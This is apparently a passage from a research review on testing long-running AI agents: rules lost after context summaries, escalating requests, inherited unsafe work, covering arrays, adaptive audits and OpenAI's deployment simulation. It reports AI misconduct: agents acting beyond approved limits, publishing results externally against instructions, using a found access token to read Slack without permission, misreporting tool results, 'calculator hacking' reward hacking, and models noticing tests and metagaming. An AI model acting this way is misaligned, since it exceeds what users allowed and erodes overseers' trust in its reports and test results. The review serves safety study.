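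In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a piece of software under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary of the conversation and about two after the tenth. For the two models with the largest contexts, summarising earlier and more often hardly changed the task scores, so a test of ordinary ability would have missed the lost rules. The agents could reread their work from disk, but the rules existed only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions on how to work and what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

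Other measurements of how much survives summarization vary widely. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 53% of safety rules after one summary and 10% after five, although its prompt included an instruction to keep them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which summaries kept 17% of the user's constraints.

When a summary drops a rule from an agent's context, the agent may then break it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, some harmless work and then a request that the rule forbade. No model broke the rule while it was still in the context. After the context had been summarised once, the models broke it 30% of the time on average, with a range from 0% to 59%. They broke it 38% of the time when an AI judge found that the summary had lost the rule, and 0% of the time when the judge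 found that the rule had survived.

Chen also tested whether context length alone could explain the violations. One model, GLM-5.1, never broke the rule in a long, unsummarised context. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen supplied a summary that omitted it, and 0% when Chen put the rule back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result. Agents never exceeded their limits with the full context or a faithful summary, but did so in 87% of runs when the summary omitted those limits. Both experiments used situations likely to produce failures, so these percentages are poor predictors of failure rates in everyday work. Chen's summaries were also unusually short, and lengthening them from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%.

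If this mechanism is at work, the hazard rate should jump after each summary instead of climbing smoothly, so it makes sense to plot failures against the number of summaries as well as the number of steps. A test that ends before the first summary cannot detect the problem. Company-specific rules lost much of their effect when they came from the user, a memory or a tool, but none when they were in the standing system instructions, which the scaffold did not summarise.

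Persistent memory can carry the problem from one session to the next. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study of software that condenses an agent's memories. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, the condensed version kept a claim but dropped the limits on how the agent could use it. Storing a label with each memory that recorded its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions. Memories also go out of date. In another study, agents whose memory only ever grew did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed. (Repeated use may affect the user's wellbeing as well, which is harder to study because heavy users differ from light ones.)

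### Requests that escalate gradually

The user's requests can also change over a run. *Boiling the Frog*, the May 2026 benchmark by Bisconti and colleagues, tests whether an agent will carry out a request it should refuse if that request comes after a series of ordinary ones. It contains 157 chains of up to 20 turns, set in a simulated office where the agent can list, read and write files. A typical chain begins with harmless edits, adds some pressure such as a deadline, and then asks for a change that would make a file unsafe, for example by weakening an approval rule. The researchers counted a failure only if the file ended up in an unsafe state they had defined in advance.

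Across nine models, the agents failed on 44.4% of the risky requests. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. About a fifth of outcomes were ambiguous and counted as safe. Counting them as failures would raise the overall rate to 64%. As a control, 22 of the chains contained only legitimate requests in similarly sensitive settings, and the agents refused just 5 of these 1,020 requests.

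The evidence that a gradual build-up itself causes failures is weaker. Failure rates were lower when the risky request came on the first turn and highest when it came between the third and the tenth. GPT-5.3 Codex failed 72% of the chains that built up most slowly, compared with 23% overall. But the early and late requests came from different scenarios, so the late ones may simply have been harder to recognise as unsafe. Each model also attempted each chain only once. A cleaner test would put the same request at turn 1 in some runs and at turn 8 in others.

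Conversations without tools show a similar decline. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a set of Japanese medical conversations, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, replies generally got worse with each turn on sensitive topics such as self-harm but stayed mostly stable on harmless ones, so the number of turns can't be the whole explanation.

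Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three small open models in much longer conversations. They used two harmful requests, with a second copy of each model playing a persistent user. Depending on the model and the request, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe, compared with 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies.

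These figures are the prevalence of unsafe replies at each point, including replies in conversations that had already gone wrong. They are not hazard rates, which would measure the chance that a conversation still safe goes wrong at the next reply, so a steady fall in safe replies does not prove that this risk keeps rising. For GPT-OSS-20B on the second request, the share of safe replies fell from 100% to 55% and then to 38%. If every conversation that went wrong had stayed wrong, the risk would have been about 11% per reply up to the sixth reply and only 0.8% per reply after that. The risk would then have risen early and fallen later, perhaps because the conversations most likely to fail had already done so. Salmani and Lewis lean towards the view that the conversation's history has a lasting effect, because replies kept getting less safe even as the simulated user's messages became milder.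 But a user can pursue a harmful aim through mild messages, and they relied on a single automatic classifier.

### Errors carried forward

An agent's mistakes stay in its context and can lead to more. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied this with a task that involved no planning, in which models repeatedly looked up a number and added it to a running total. Models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. Asking them to check their work did not fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably, but that works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older.

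According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which builds on that experiment, larger models had the same weakness, but it disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. Current agents mostly reason this way, so the effect may be smaller for them. The evidence also comes from arithmetic, so an unsafe action may not make the next one more likely by the same amount.

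Shortening the history therefore removes old errors but may also remove the rules. To protect the rules while shortening the history, Chen copied the rule back into the context after every summary, which returned violations to 0% and added about 47 tokens (word fragments).

### Unsafe work inherited from another agent

Long jobs often pass from one agent or session to another. Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the first agent has already acted unsafely. Their September 2026 benchmark, RogueHandoff-20, has 20 scenarios in areas such as finance, medical communication and software release. They tested each model on every scenario under three conditions: a legitimate task, a direct request for the harmful action, and an instruction to continue from an unfinished record of another agent's unsafe work. Those records came from a model modified to weaken its refusals. They used a log that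 the agents could not alter to check whether the second agent itself carried out the prohibited action.

| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

The direct request is the important control because it shows how much harm the objective alone would produce. For DeepSeek, nine scenarios were safe after a direct request but harmful after a handover, and none showed the reverse. For GLM-5.3, the counts were seven and zero. Those differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but Qwen's 5-point difference could easily be.

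The normal-task column is weak evidence of how often agents go wrong by themselves. Each model ran each scenario once per condition, and zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.9%. The inherited records were also artificial, and real ones may be more or less persuasive. Nor does a lack of harm mean that an agent completed the task safely. When the researchers handed over only part of the record, DeepSeek caused no harm in 60 runs, but it completed no tasks safely because it timed out or left the job unresolved.

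Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a system that rarely fails from a clean start can fail often later, so a test of long jobs should include runs that begin in the middle, with flawed work already in place. The researchers did not, however, observe a failure spreading through a chain of agents.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures of this kind in real use. The model involved was a general-purpose one built to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to it and monitored its use. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing tests had not caught.

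Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached a restriction. This model often kept trying, and sometimes found a way to act outside its approved limits. In one case, it published results outside the company although the user had told it to share them only internally. In another, it took steps that might each have looked acceptable but added up to something no one would have approved, which safeguards that check one action at a time could miss.

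OpenAI paused access and made four changes:

- It built new tests from the incidents, and found that doing better on them led to safer behaviour in real use.
- It trained the model to remember instructions on long runs, having found that its models got worse at this as runs grew longer.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing and more control over it.

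OpenAI tested the monitoring by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low severity. At least one miss did no damage only because a command timed out, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards since. The company paused again in September 2026 after a separate failure in a training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

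In the July account, OpenAI did not say how many people used the model, how many runs or steps they started, how many failures occurred, or how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. Without those numbers, "no serious circumvention" is hard to interpret. By the rule of three, 300 clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%, and 30,000 clean runs with a rate of up to 0.01%. OpenAI also changed the model, the monitoring and the user controls together, so outsiders can't tell how much each one helped.

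The account also doesn't show whether the risk per step was constant or rising. OpenAI says that persistence gave the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, which would be true even if the risk were constant. It also says that memory for instructions got worse on long runs, which suggests that the risk rose. Both may be true. A company that logs whole trajectories could find out by counting the steps and the first failures in each stretch of the runs.

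## How can harmful combinations be searched for before release?

Developers can rarely test every configuration of a product. A coding assistant with ten settings and three options for each has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 configurations. At ten minutes a run, testing each one once would take one machine 410 days. A shorter search must skip most of them, and which ones it can safely skip depends on how many components a harmful combination is likely to involve.

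### Covering arrays

If a failure needs only two particular options, a tester doesn't have to run every configuration that contains them. Ten settings with three options each form 45 pairs of settings, and each of those allows nine pairs of options, for a total of 405. A single test covers 45 of these option pairs. A covering array is a list of tests in which every pair of options appears at least once. Stronger arrays cover every triple of options, of which there are 3,240 here, or larger groups.

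The table shows a nine-test array from Grömping (2026), *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables*, applied to an invented assistant with four settings.

| Test | Browser | Memory | File permission | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | Read | A |
| 2 | Search only | Per user | Edit | A |
| 3 | Full | Shared | Delete | A |
| 4 | None | Per user | Delete | B |
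| 5 | Search only | Shared | Read | B |
| 6 | Full | None | Edit | B |
| 7 | None | Shared | Edit | C |
| 8 | Search only | None | Delete | C |
| 9 | Full | Per user | Read | C |

This assistant has 81 configurations and 54 pairs of options. The nine tests include each pair exactly once. For example, the full browser appears once with each kind of memory, each permission and each model.

With ten settings, 14 tests cover all the pairs. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues, 2019) lists 14 as the proven minimum. For larger groups of settings, *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) lists the smallest test sets known at the time.

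| Options in each group | Groups to cover | Tests in the best array known in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 405 | 14 |
| 3 | 3,240 | 45 |
| 4 | 17,010 | 159 |
| 5 | 61,236 | 483 |
| 6 | 153,090 | 1,449 |

Even covering every group of six settings takes only about 2.5% of the 59,049 configurations. Adding settings also requires few extra tests. The same 45 tests cover every triple among fourteen three-option settings, which have almost 4.8 million configurations, according to *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (Hiess and Kampel, 2025).

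The standard online tables of array sizes went offline in 2025 after the mathematician who maintained them retired, although Grömping points to surviving copies. The tables list only sizes, but a tester can generate the actual tests with software such as ACTS, which NIST says can cover groups of two to six. Some combinations are impossible in real products, such as permission to delete files in an assistant with no file tool, so the tester has to exclude those and still cover the rest.

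### How many components does a failure need?

An array for pairs does not guarantee coverage of triples. Its 14 tests can include at most 1,680 of the 3,240 triples, or about half. Whether the missing triples matter depends on how failures arise, and the best evidence on that comes from ordinary software.

Researchers at NIST examined failure reports from several fields and counted how many conditions had to coincide to trigger each failure. In a NASA database application, one condition was enough to trigger 67% of the failures, two or fewer accounted for 93%, and three or fewer for 98%. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo concluded in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) that relatively few conditions cause failures in a variety of fields. NIST's *Our Research Program* gives six as the most conditions needed to trigger any failure, based on thousands of reports.

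The cases include 15 years of medical device recalls. One device failed when its altitude adjustment was at 0 meters and its total flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. Kuhn's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* uses this as an example of a failure that testing all pairs would catch. These counts may be somewhat biased, because a failure that needs eight conditions would be rare and hard to diagnose, and so less likely to be reported.

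If no fault needs more than n conditions, testing every combination of n conditions is as good as testing everything. Kuhn and colleagues say this holds only if the variables have a few discrete values and the software's behavior does not depend on complex sequences of events. AI agents tend to violate both requirements. The instructions, notes and web pages they read are free text, and an agent's action at step 400 may depend on what happened at step 12. A covering array whose only memory settings were "on" and "off" would probably have missed the failures in the memory experiment, which depended on what the notes contained.

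A tester can partly fix this by turning content and history into settings. Memory could be empty, filled with neutral notes, or filled by a user who kept telling the agent to stop asking for confirmation. Runs could end before or after the scaffold first summarizes the context. The array then covers these conditions too, but only the versions the tester specified.

The faults also work differently. The device's fault could be a single faulty line of code that applies when both conditions hold, but a model has no such line, and many small influences may push it toward a bad action. Nobody seems to have produced a count like NIST's for AI agents, so nobody can say whether testing pairs, triples or groups of six is enough.

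Covering arrays also seem to have few published uses on agents. NIST lists autonomous systems and machine learning among the applications of combinatorial coverage, the share of combinations that a set of tests includes. The agent experiments discussed so far chose configurations in other ways, such as running all eight configurations of the Lean agent. Covering arrays are a sensible way to choose tests for agents, but they are not yet as well proven there as in conventional software.

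### When the same test can pass or fail

The device in NIST's example presumably fails every time the two conditions hold, but an agent may fail only once in a hundred runs of the same configuration, so a single pass is weak evidence that the configuration is safe. If a combination fails 1% of the time, testers need about 300 runs of that configuration by the rule of three (exactly 299) to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

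Running each of the 14 tests 299 times takes 4,186 runs, compared with about 17.7 million for all 59,049 configurations.

With nearly the same number of runs, the tester can use the 45-test array for triples. Every pair of options appears in at least three of its tests, because the pair has to appear with each option of every other setting. Running each test 100 times takes 4,500 runs and gives every pair at least 300. It also gives the tester at least a 63% chance of seeing a failure from a triple that fails 1% of the time. Combining a pair's runs across tests works only if the pair fails at about the same rate whatever the other settings are. If the failure also needs a third option, the 63% figure for triples applies.

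The search has a 95% chance of finding each bad pair. If there are ten bad pairs and these chances are independent, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one.

Failures can also occur without any harmful combination. If every configuration fails in 0.1% of runs, 4,500 runs will produce four or five failures on average, and each failed run contains 45 pairs of options that could be mistaken for the cause. A single failure is therefore a reason to rerun the configuration, but it doesn't show that a combination caused the failure.

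Testing on harder tasks can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. If the tester finds tasks on which the bad combination fails 10% of the time, 29 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The measured failure rate applies to those tasks, not to ordinary use.

### Factorial experiments and the price of an interaction

Covering arrays are good for finding failures but poor for identifying their causes. In the nine-test table, the full browser and shared memory occur together only in test 3, which also has permission to delete files. If test 3 fails often, the results can't show which pair is responsible. Grömping notes that in arrays of this kind, estimating the separate effect of each setting uses up all the information, leaving none to estimate interactions.

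A factorial experiment, like the one on the Lean agent, can measure interactions because it runs every combination. With two components, every run counts toward the estimate for both. Using the earlier notation, with r10 for the browser alone and r01 for memory alone, the browser's main effect is its average effect across assistants with and without memory:

(r11 + r10) / 2 − (r01 + r00) / 2

The interaction, r11 − r10 − r01 + r00, gives each of the four failure rates twice the weight that a main effect does, so its random error is twice as large. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so detecting an interaction takes four times the total sample needed for a main effect of the same size. If the interaction is half as large, it takes sixteen times the sample.

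Suppose the failure rate is around 10%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a main effect of 4 percentage points takes about 1,770 runs in total across the four configurations. Detecting an interaction of 4 points takes about 7,060 runs, and an interaction of 2 points about 28,300.

These multiples matter least for the failures this search is mainly meant to find. In the strict case, where only the full combination ever fails, the interaction is exactly twice as large as either main effect. This offsets the larger error in estimating it, so detecting either effect takes the same number of runs. The invented coding assistant from the first section comes close to this case. Its browser has a main effect of 0.7 points and the interaction is 1.2 points, so detecting them takes about 790 and 1,080 runs per configuration, respectively.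 Interactions take many more runs to detect when one component makes another's failures only slightly more common.

Main effects can also mislead in the strict case. A browser that is harmless without a memory still raises the average failure rate, because half of the assistants in the experiment have a memory. A developer who looked only at main effects would wrongly conclude that the browser causes failures even in assistants without a memory.

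Starace's comparison was a factorial experiment on agents, although it measured ability, not safety. Testing 15 pairings of scaffold and model, with three attempts at each of 139 questions, required 6,255 runs. The scaffold's effect differed significantly between models, which is called an interaction.

Two practical problems in that experiment would also affect a safety test. First, attempts at the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so Starace resampled whole questions when calculating the uncertainty. Second, only 5,907 runs finished, and half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level were incomplete, mostly because of the software fault mentioned earlier.

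### Ablation: working back from a failure

Once a configuration has failed repeatedly, the tester can use ablation to find which components contribute to the failure. This means removing one component or resetting it to a safe default, rerunning the same tasks, and restoring the component before trying the next. Testing ten components this way takes eleven configurations, including the original.

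If removing the right component cuts a failure rate from 1.5% to 0.2%, the tester needs about 780 runs per configuration to detect the drop, or nearly 8,600 in total. Tasks where the agent fails often need far fewer runs. Detecting a fall from 30% to 5% takes about 33 runs per configuration, or roughly 360 in total. But tasks picked because the agent had just failed them will tend to look worse than they are, partly by bad luck, so the tester needs fresh runs of the original configuration before comparing it with the others.

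If removing a component lowers the failure rate, the failure depends on that component in that configuration. To check whether the components identified this way are enough to cause the failure, the tester can switch them on together and leave everything else at its default. If the failure returns, the combination is small and the developer knows what to fix. If it doesn't, something else in the original configuration also matters.

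Ablating one component at a time can miss the cause of a failure when another component has the same effect. Suppose a misleading page can reach the assistant through either the browser or an email tool. Removing only one of them changes little because the other still delivers the page, so the tester has to remove both to see that they matter. This might be why switching off the science agents' tools or memory did so little to restore their safety, though nobody has tested this explanation. Removing components in groups, such as half the tools at a time, is a reasonable precaution.

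Removing a component can also lower the failure rate by breaking the agent. Winston and Just, in *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, examined failures in two older tool-using systems, including Gorilla, which chooses a machine-learning tool to suit each request. In 40% of Gorilla's failures, it named no tool or one that did not exist. A test that counts only harmful actions would score such a run as safe. Testers should therefore be suspicious of any "fix" that sharply reduces the number of completed tasks.

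### Adaptive search

With the methods described so far, testers can choose most tests in advance. An adaptive search uses earlier results to choose later tests, and runs more tests where failures seem likely. If the first fifty tests produce two failures, both with shared memory, the next fifty might all use shared memory with different tools. This can save a lot of time when an expert has to grade each result.

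Ordinary statistics don't allow this. A tester who checks a conventional significance test after every result, and stops as soon as it looks convincing, will eventually "find" a problem in a system that has none. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, published a way around this in May. They treat the audit as a series of bets. Before each case, the auditor picks a group of inputs and bets that the system performs below a target on that group. If the system actually meets the target on every group, no betting strategy makes money on average, however cleverly the auditor picks. The chance that the auditor's money ever grows twentyfold is then at most 5%, so the auditor can stop at that point and report a weakness. (Statisticians call this running total an e-process.)

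Suppose the target is 90% correct and the auditor bets that the true figure is 70%. Each wrong answer triples the auditor's money and each right answer reduces it by about 22%. Three wrong answers in the first four cases would be enough to stop.

Zhou and colleagues tested an automated auditor on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, above the target of 83%, but its accuracy in the 28 categories ranged from 58% to 100%. The auditor was not given the categories, but it learned to concentrate on the weak ones. In simulations with planted weaknesses, adaptive audits detected them more often than sampling plans fixed in advance. An auditor with prior knowledge of where to look could finish in 15 to 25 cases in these simulations.

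A system can fail such an audit before the auditor has used the full budget of cases, which is set in advance. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can give meaningful evidence for a pass until the budget runs out. Even then, a pass covers only the weaknesses that the auditor was capable of finding. In the simulations, the fixed plans often passed systems that had a planted weakness.

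The method has not yet been used to search for harmful configurations. Zhou and colleagues searched for groups of inputs on which a single system performed poorly. A developer could treat the settings as part of the input, but the experiments looked only for groups that made up at least 5% of inputs. If the developer weighted all 59,049 configurations equally, those with a given pair of options would make up 11% of the total and meet this threshold, while those with a given triple would make up only 3.7% and fall below it.

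Rare failures are even harder to detect. If the acceptable failure rate is 0.1% and a bad combination fails 1% of the time, the auditor would typically need a few hundred runs of that combination to show that it exceeds the acceptable rate, even after correctly guessing which combination to test. Adaptive search saves runs on harmless combinations, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to detect a rare failure in the harmful one.

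The developer cannot use the failure rate from an adaptive search to estimate how common failures will be in use, because the search targets hard cases. To estimate that, the developer needs a separate set of tests drawn at random from tasks like those users will bring.

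## Can real use be replayed through a new model before release?

Before a new model has any users, a developer can test it on recent conversations with the old one. In deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI researchers published in June 2026, the new model writes the next reply in many of those conversations. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how common they will be in real use, which the developer can check after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The forecasts were good at showing which failures would become much more or less common, but one failure that depended on a tool was 21 times as common as forecast.

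### How the replay works

1. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of failure that are not yet on the researchers' list.
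4. For each kind on the list, an AI grader with fixed instructions labels the replies. If it flags 25 of 100,000 replies as hateful, the forecast is 25 per 100,000.
5. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

A random sample of real conversations, unlike a set of deliberately hard tests, can show how often users will meet a failure. It also contains combinations of requests, history and tool results that no tester would think of. Covering more of these combinations takes more computing rather than more test writing.

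The sample included only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, with identifying information removed. It excluded business accounts, conversations with file attachments, and everything that came through Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) or other companies' software. The forecasts therefore apply better to ordinary chat than to the agents that companies build for themselves.

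### How good were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work the model has not done. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release in March 2026, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before they first looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

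The table gives six of the 20 rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

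Lying about tools means misreporting what a tool returned or inventing a result. Its rate tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. For each of the last three rows, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose.

The researchers compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that OpenAI already used for launch decisions, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Across three releases and nine kinds of harmful content, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the test could not show a change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult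 prompts 9 times, both close to chance.

The preregistered overall test was harder. It asked whether the simulation could beat the assumption that every rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. The test scored each forecast rate p by how improbable it made the K failures that the grader found in N real replies:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Averaged over the 20 kinds of failure, the simulation scored slightly worse than the no-change assumption, and the significance test gave no support for the simulation (p = 0.66). The result is closer to a tie than a clear loss, because common failures dominate the average. Leaving out only fabricated facts would have put the simulation ahead, while leaving out only lying about tools would have put it much further behind.

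The simulation was more accurate than the no-change assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. But this comparison favors the simulation, because the researchers selected those failures for having changed. Of the 9 kinds that changed less, the simulation was more accurate on only 3. A developer doesn't know before release which group a failure will fall into.

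OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If a typical forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate has a roughly even chance of being between 6.7 and 15. This accuracy is often enough to warn of a threefold rise, but not to confirm a 20% improvement.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, which sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. A user could easily think the answer came from a web source. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns behavior that scores well in training without doing what the training was meant to reward. It is also strictly a combination failure, since a model without a browser can't do it. Its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest OpenAI measured for any misaligned behavior in these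 releases.

The researchers found that their audit, which examined replies GPT-5.1 had written in old GPT-5 conversations, would have caught calculator hacking before release. The old conversations didn't need to contain any calculator hacking, because GPT-5.1 produced it once it had a browser and a suitable question. A test suite built from past failures would probably not have included a test for it. Still, this is a single success, on a fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about.

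The forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. Calculator hacking was forecast to fall by about 85% from GPT-5.2's rate, but it tripled. The forecast implied 17 cases per million replies and the actual rate was 352, so it was wrong by a factor of about 21. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about 3.

In July 2026 OpenAI simulated the release of GPT-5.6 Sol and saw no calculator hacking. The company had changed the simulation considerably by then, so it may no longer understate this failure. But if it still understated the rate 21-fold, a real rate of 35 per 100,000 would produce fewer than two cases on average in 100,000 simulated replies, and about 18% of samples that size would contain none.

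### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. After GPT-5.4's release, Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Any difference between that replay and GPT-5.4's real replies must come from the environment (or chance), since the model and the conversations are the same. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

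actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / replay of old conversations)

The first ratio measures the effect of the environment, and the second measures the effect of the change in conversations. These effects can offset each other, for instance if the environment hides half of the failures but the old conversations contain twice as many opportunities for them.

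With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of failure would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. That is encouraging because the software, unlike what people will ask, is under the developer's control.

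A developer can also measure the environment's error before release by replaying the old model's conversations through the old model. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. However, the trouble with GPT-5.4 came from the extremes, which a median doesn't reflect. OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that any bias common to both cancels out. It is doubtful that the two share the same bias when one model uses a tool in a way the other doesn't.

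Improving the simulation also makes its past accuracy harder to check. By July, OpenAI had changed the method so much that it could no longer fairly compare its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 with what happened.

Failure rates also drift while a model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within a release with how much rates changed between releases. The variation within a release was larger for the typical kind of failure, but the changes between releases were larger for the kinds that varied most. Some of the drift may occur because OpenAI edits the model's standing instructions after release, which changes the configuration. The researchers drew their conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones would have reduced the error. The choice of control also matters, because drift of this size can look like an effect of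 the new model in a simple before-and-after comparison.

### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because most of what the model needs is in the text. Replaying a coding agent's work is harder. The agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since. Recreating their earlier state is often impossible. Giving an unreleased model the real tools would be dangerous, since it could delete data or leak secrets during the test.

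OpenAI's solution is to have another model play the part of the tools. When the coding agent sends a command, this tool simulator writes the response that the real tool would plausibly have given. Williams and colleagues tried it on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using Codex. The original runs came from GPT-5.4, and the new model under test was GPT-5.5. They gave the simulator four aids:

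- the record of the original run, so that an identical command gets an identical result
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where the simulator could run commands
- a searchable database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- read-only access to network services

The original record also lets the simulator reproduce temporary faults, such as a service that was down that day, which matters for safety because unexpected tool failures often trigger misbehavior. The record is less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one, because the simulator then has to invent more, and those are also the runs in which the new model is most likely to do something new.

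To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the start of a conversation and two continuations, one real and one simulated. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. Random guessing would give 50%. Each aid helped when tested separately, and the gains seemed to add up.

Simulated runs that fool a judge can still give an inaccurate failure rate. A run might look natural but omit the one error message that would have made the agent misbehave. The researchers therefore also had GPT-5.4 redo its own runs with simulated tools, and the rates of misaligned behavior were similar to the real ones, roughly within the margins of error. In later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated runs passed for real 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. The simulations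 may have become less realistic, or the newer judge may be better at spotting them.

The best evidence that this works for agents comes from GPT-5.6 Sol. The simulation indicated that the model would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI counts an action as severe if a reasonable user probably wouldn't anticipate it and would strongly object, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When employees started using the model, OpenAI monitored their runs and found an increase of similar size.

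For the next model, the simulation instead pointed to a drop in severe behavior. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company replayed 54,218 coding tasks through both models. Its monitor flagged severe behavior in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (0.135%). The comparison is fair because both models were given the same tasks, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance. In one of Astra's flagged runs, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. It found a service's secret access token and used it to read Slack messages without permission. The monitor flagged Astra more often than its predecessor for searching out credentials, even though severe flags fell overall.

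### Can the model tell that it is in a simulation?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some tests of model behavior. If a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test, its score won't predict how it behaves in real use.

Williams and colleagues checked in three ways whether GPT-5.2 suspected it was being tested. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from real use or a test. They searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies, for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment. They also searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored.

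| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy labels it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62–76% | 0.8–29% |

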